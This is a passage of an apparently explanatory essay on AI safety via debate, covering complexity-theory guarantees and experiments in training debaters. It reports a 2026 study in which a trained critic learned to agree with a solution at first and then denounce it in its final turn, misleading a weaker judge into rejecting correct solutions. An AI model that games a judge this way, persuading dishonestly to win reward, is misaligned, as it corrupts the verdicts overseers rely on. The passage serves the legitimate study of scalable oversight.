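Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as its instances get longer without limit, but people ask questions of a particular length. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is faster than one that takes n¹⁰ steps for every n from 2 to 58, although only the second runs in polynomial time. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability, because most of its results concern the limiting behaviour of fully general, deterministic solutions.

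One comment on Hubinger's post extends this objection by pointing out that a problem belongs to P if a fast algorithm *exists*, even if nobody knows it. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find the proof. Similarly, a general AI asked to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine might invent a new way to solve the equations. The problem would have been in P all along, but nobody would have written the program yet. If most of AI's advantage over people comes from finding such programs, a comparison between P and PSPACE doesn't capture it.

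The objection is fair to the class labels, but the proofs also give exact counts for questions of a fixed size, which hold whatever happens as the questions grow. The prime-counting game settles a dispute about 32 numbers with five halvings and one primality test. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. These counts still depend on an honest player who can find the faulty half or gate, but an experiment can test whether a particular model can do so on a particular task.

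### Experiments with trained debaters

Irving and colleagues ran one such experiment in 2018 using MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents chose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, whereas a debater using ordinary language has far more freedom to lie. These debates were also very short.

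Progress with language models was slower. Early studies found promising results with human debaters, and with models that picked the best of several arguments without further training, but a 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly increase judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first work to show that training models to debate makes their judges more accurate.

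In July 2026, a team in the MATS research programme reported on debaters trained by reinforcement learning to argue about competition mathematics. A proposer solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a judge decided whether it was right. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and then the critic spoke last. The proposer and critic both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the team also trained proposers without a critic, rewarding one for the judge's approval and another for correct answers.

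The proposers' accuracy rose in every case. With the weak judge, both versions of debate fell between the two comparisons, as the team had expected. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods were no longer clearly different, probably because that judge was already right almost every time. The ranking is tentative because the team ran each setting only once and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than for the comparison.

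Meanwhile, the weak judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It often agreed at first that a solution was right, then denounced the solution in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge followed the same trend more slowly.

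The proposer kept improving while the judge rejected its correct work, probably because training assigned credit by comparing eight debates about the same problem. Suppose the judge rejects 95% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones. Most verdicts on correct solutions are then mistaken, but a correct solution still earns more on average than a wrong one, so training favours it. The class theorems require a correct verdict on every question, but the proposer can learn from far less accurate judging.

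These results do not contradict the PSPACE theorem. The theorem is that *some* judge makes the player with the correct claim win, and a judge who gives in to harsh language does not meet that condition. The team blamed the protocol, because the critic gained from every rejection, was not penalized for dishonesty and spoke last. In the theorem, Bob also gains from every "no" and may speak last, but neither does any harm when the judge is a program that checks a formula. When the judge can be swayed, training can move towards optimal play and away from honest criticism.

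The team suggested penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless objection, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. In 2021, Barnes had instead proposed optimising the debaters only mildly, because the most persuasive argument probably exploits some quirk of human psychology. This would give up the theorem's guarantee, which holds only at or near the optimum, to protect a judge who does not meet the theorem's conditions.

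It is also unclear how much debate benefits from having two players improve against each other. Arcadia Alignment's experiments selected the best of several attempts instead of training the models. Choosing the best of ten already raised accuracy by 20–40%, and optimising the critic as well added no significant improvement. If this holds more generally, debate's benefits so far come mostly from having a critic at all, and equilibrium theory explains little of them. However, picking the best of a few samples finds only strategies that a model already uses occasionally, while reinforcement learning can develop new ones, such as the critic's habit of agreeing first and attacking last, which emerged over many rounds of training.

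In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, a protocol whose theorem allows for limited players. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions. They still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. Matching the rewards is not enough to ensure that the guarantee applies, because the proof does not show how to train the estimator it needs.
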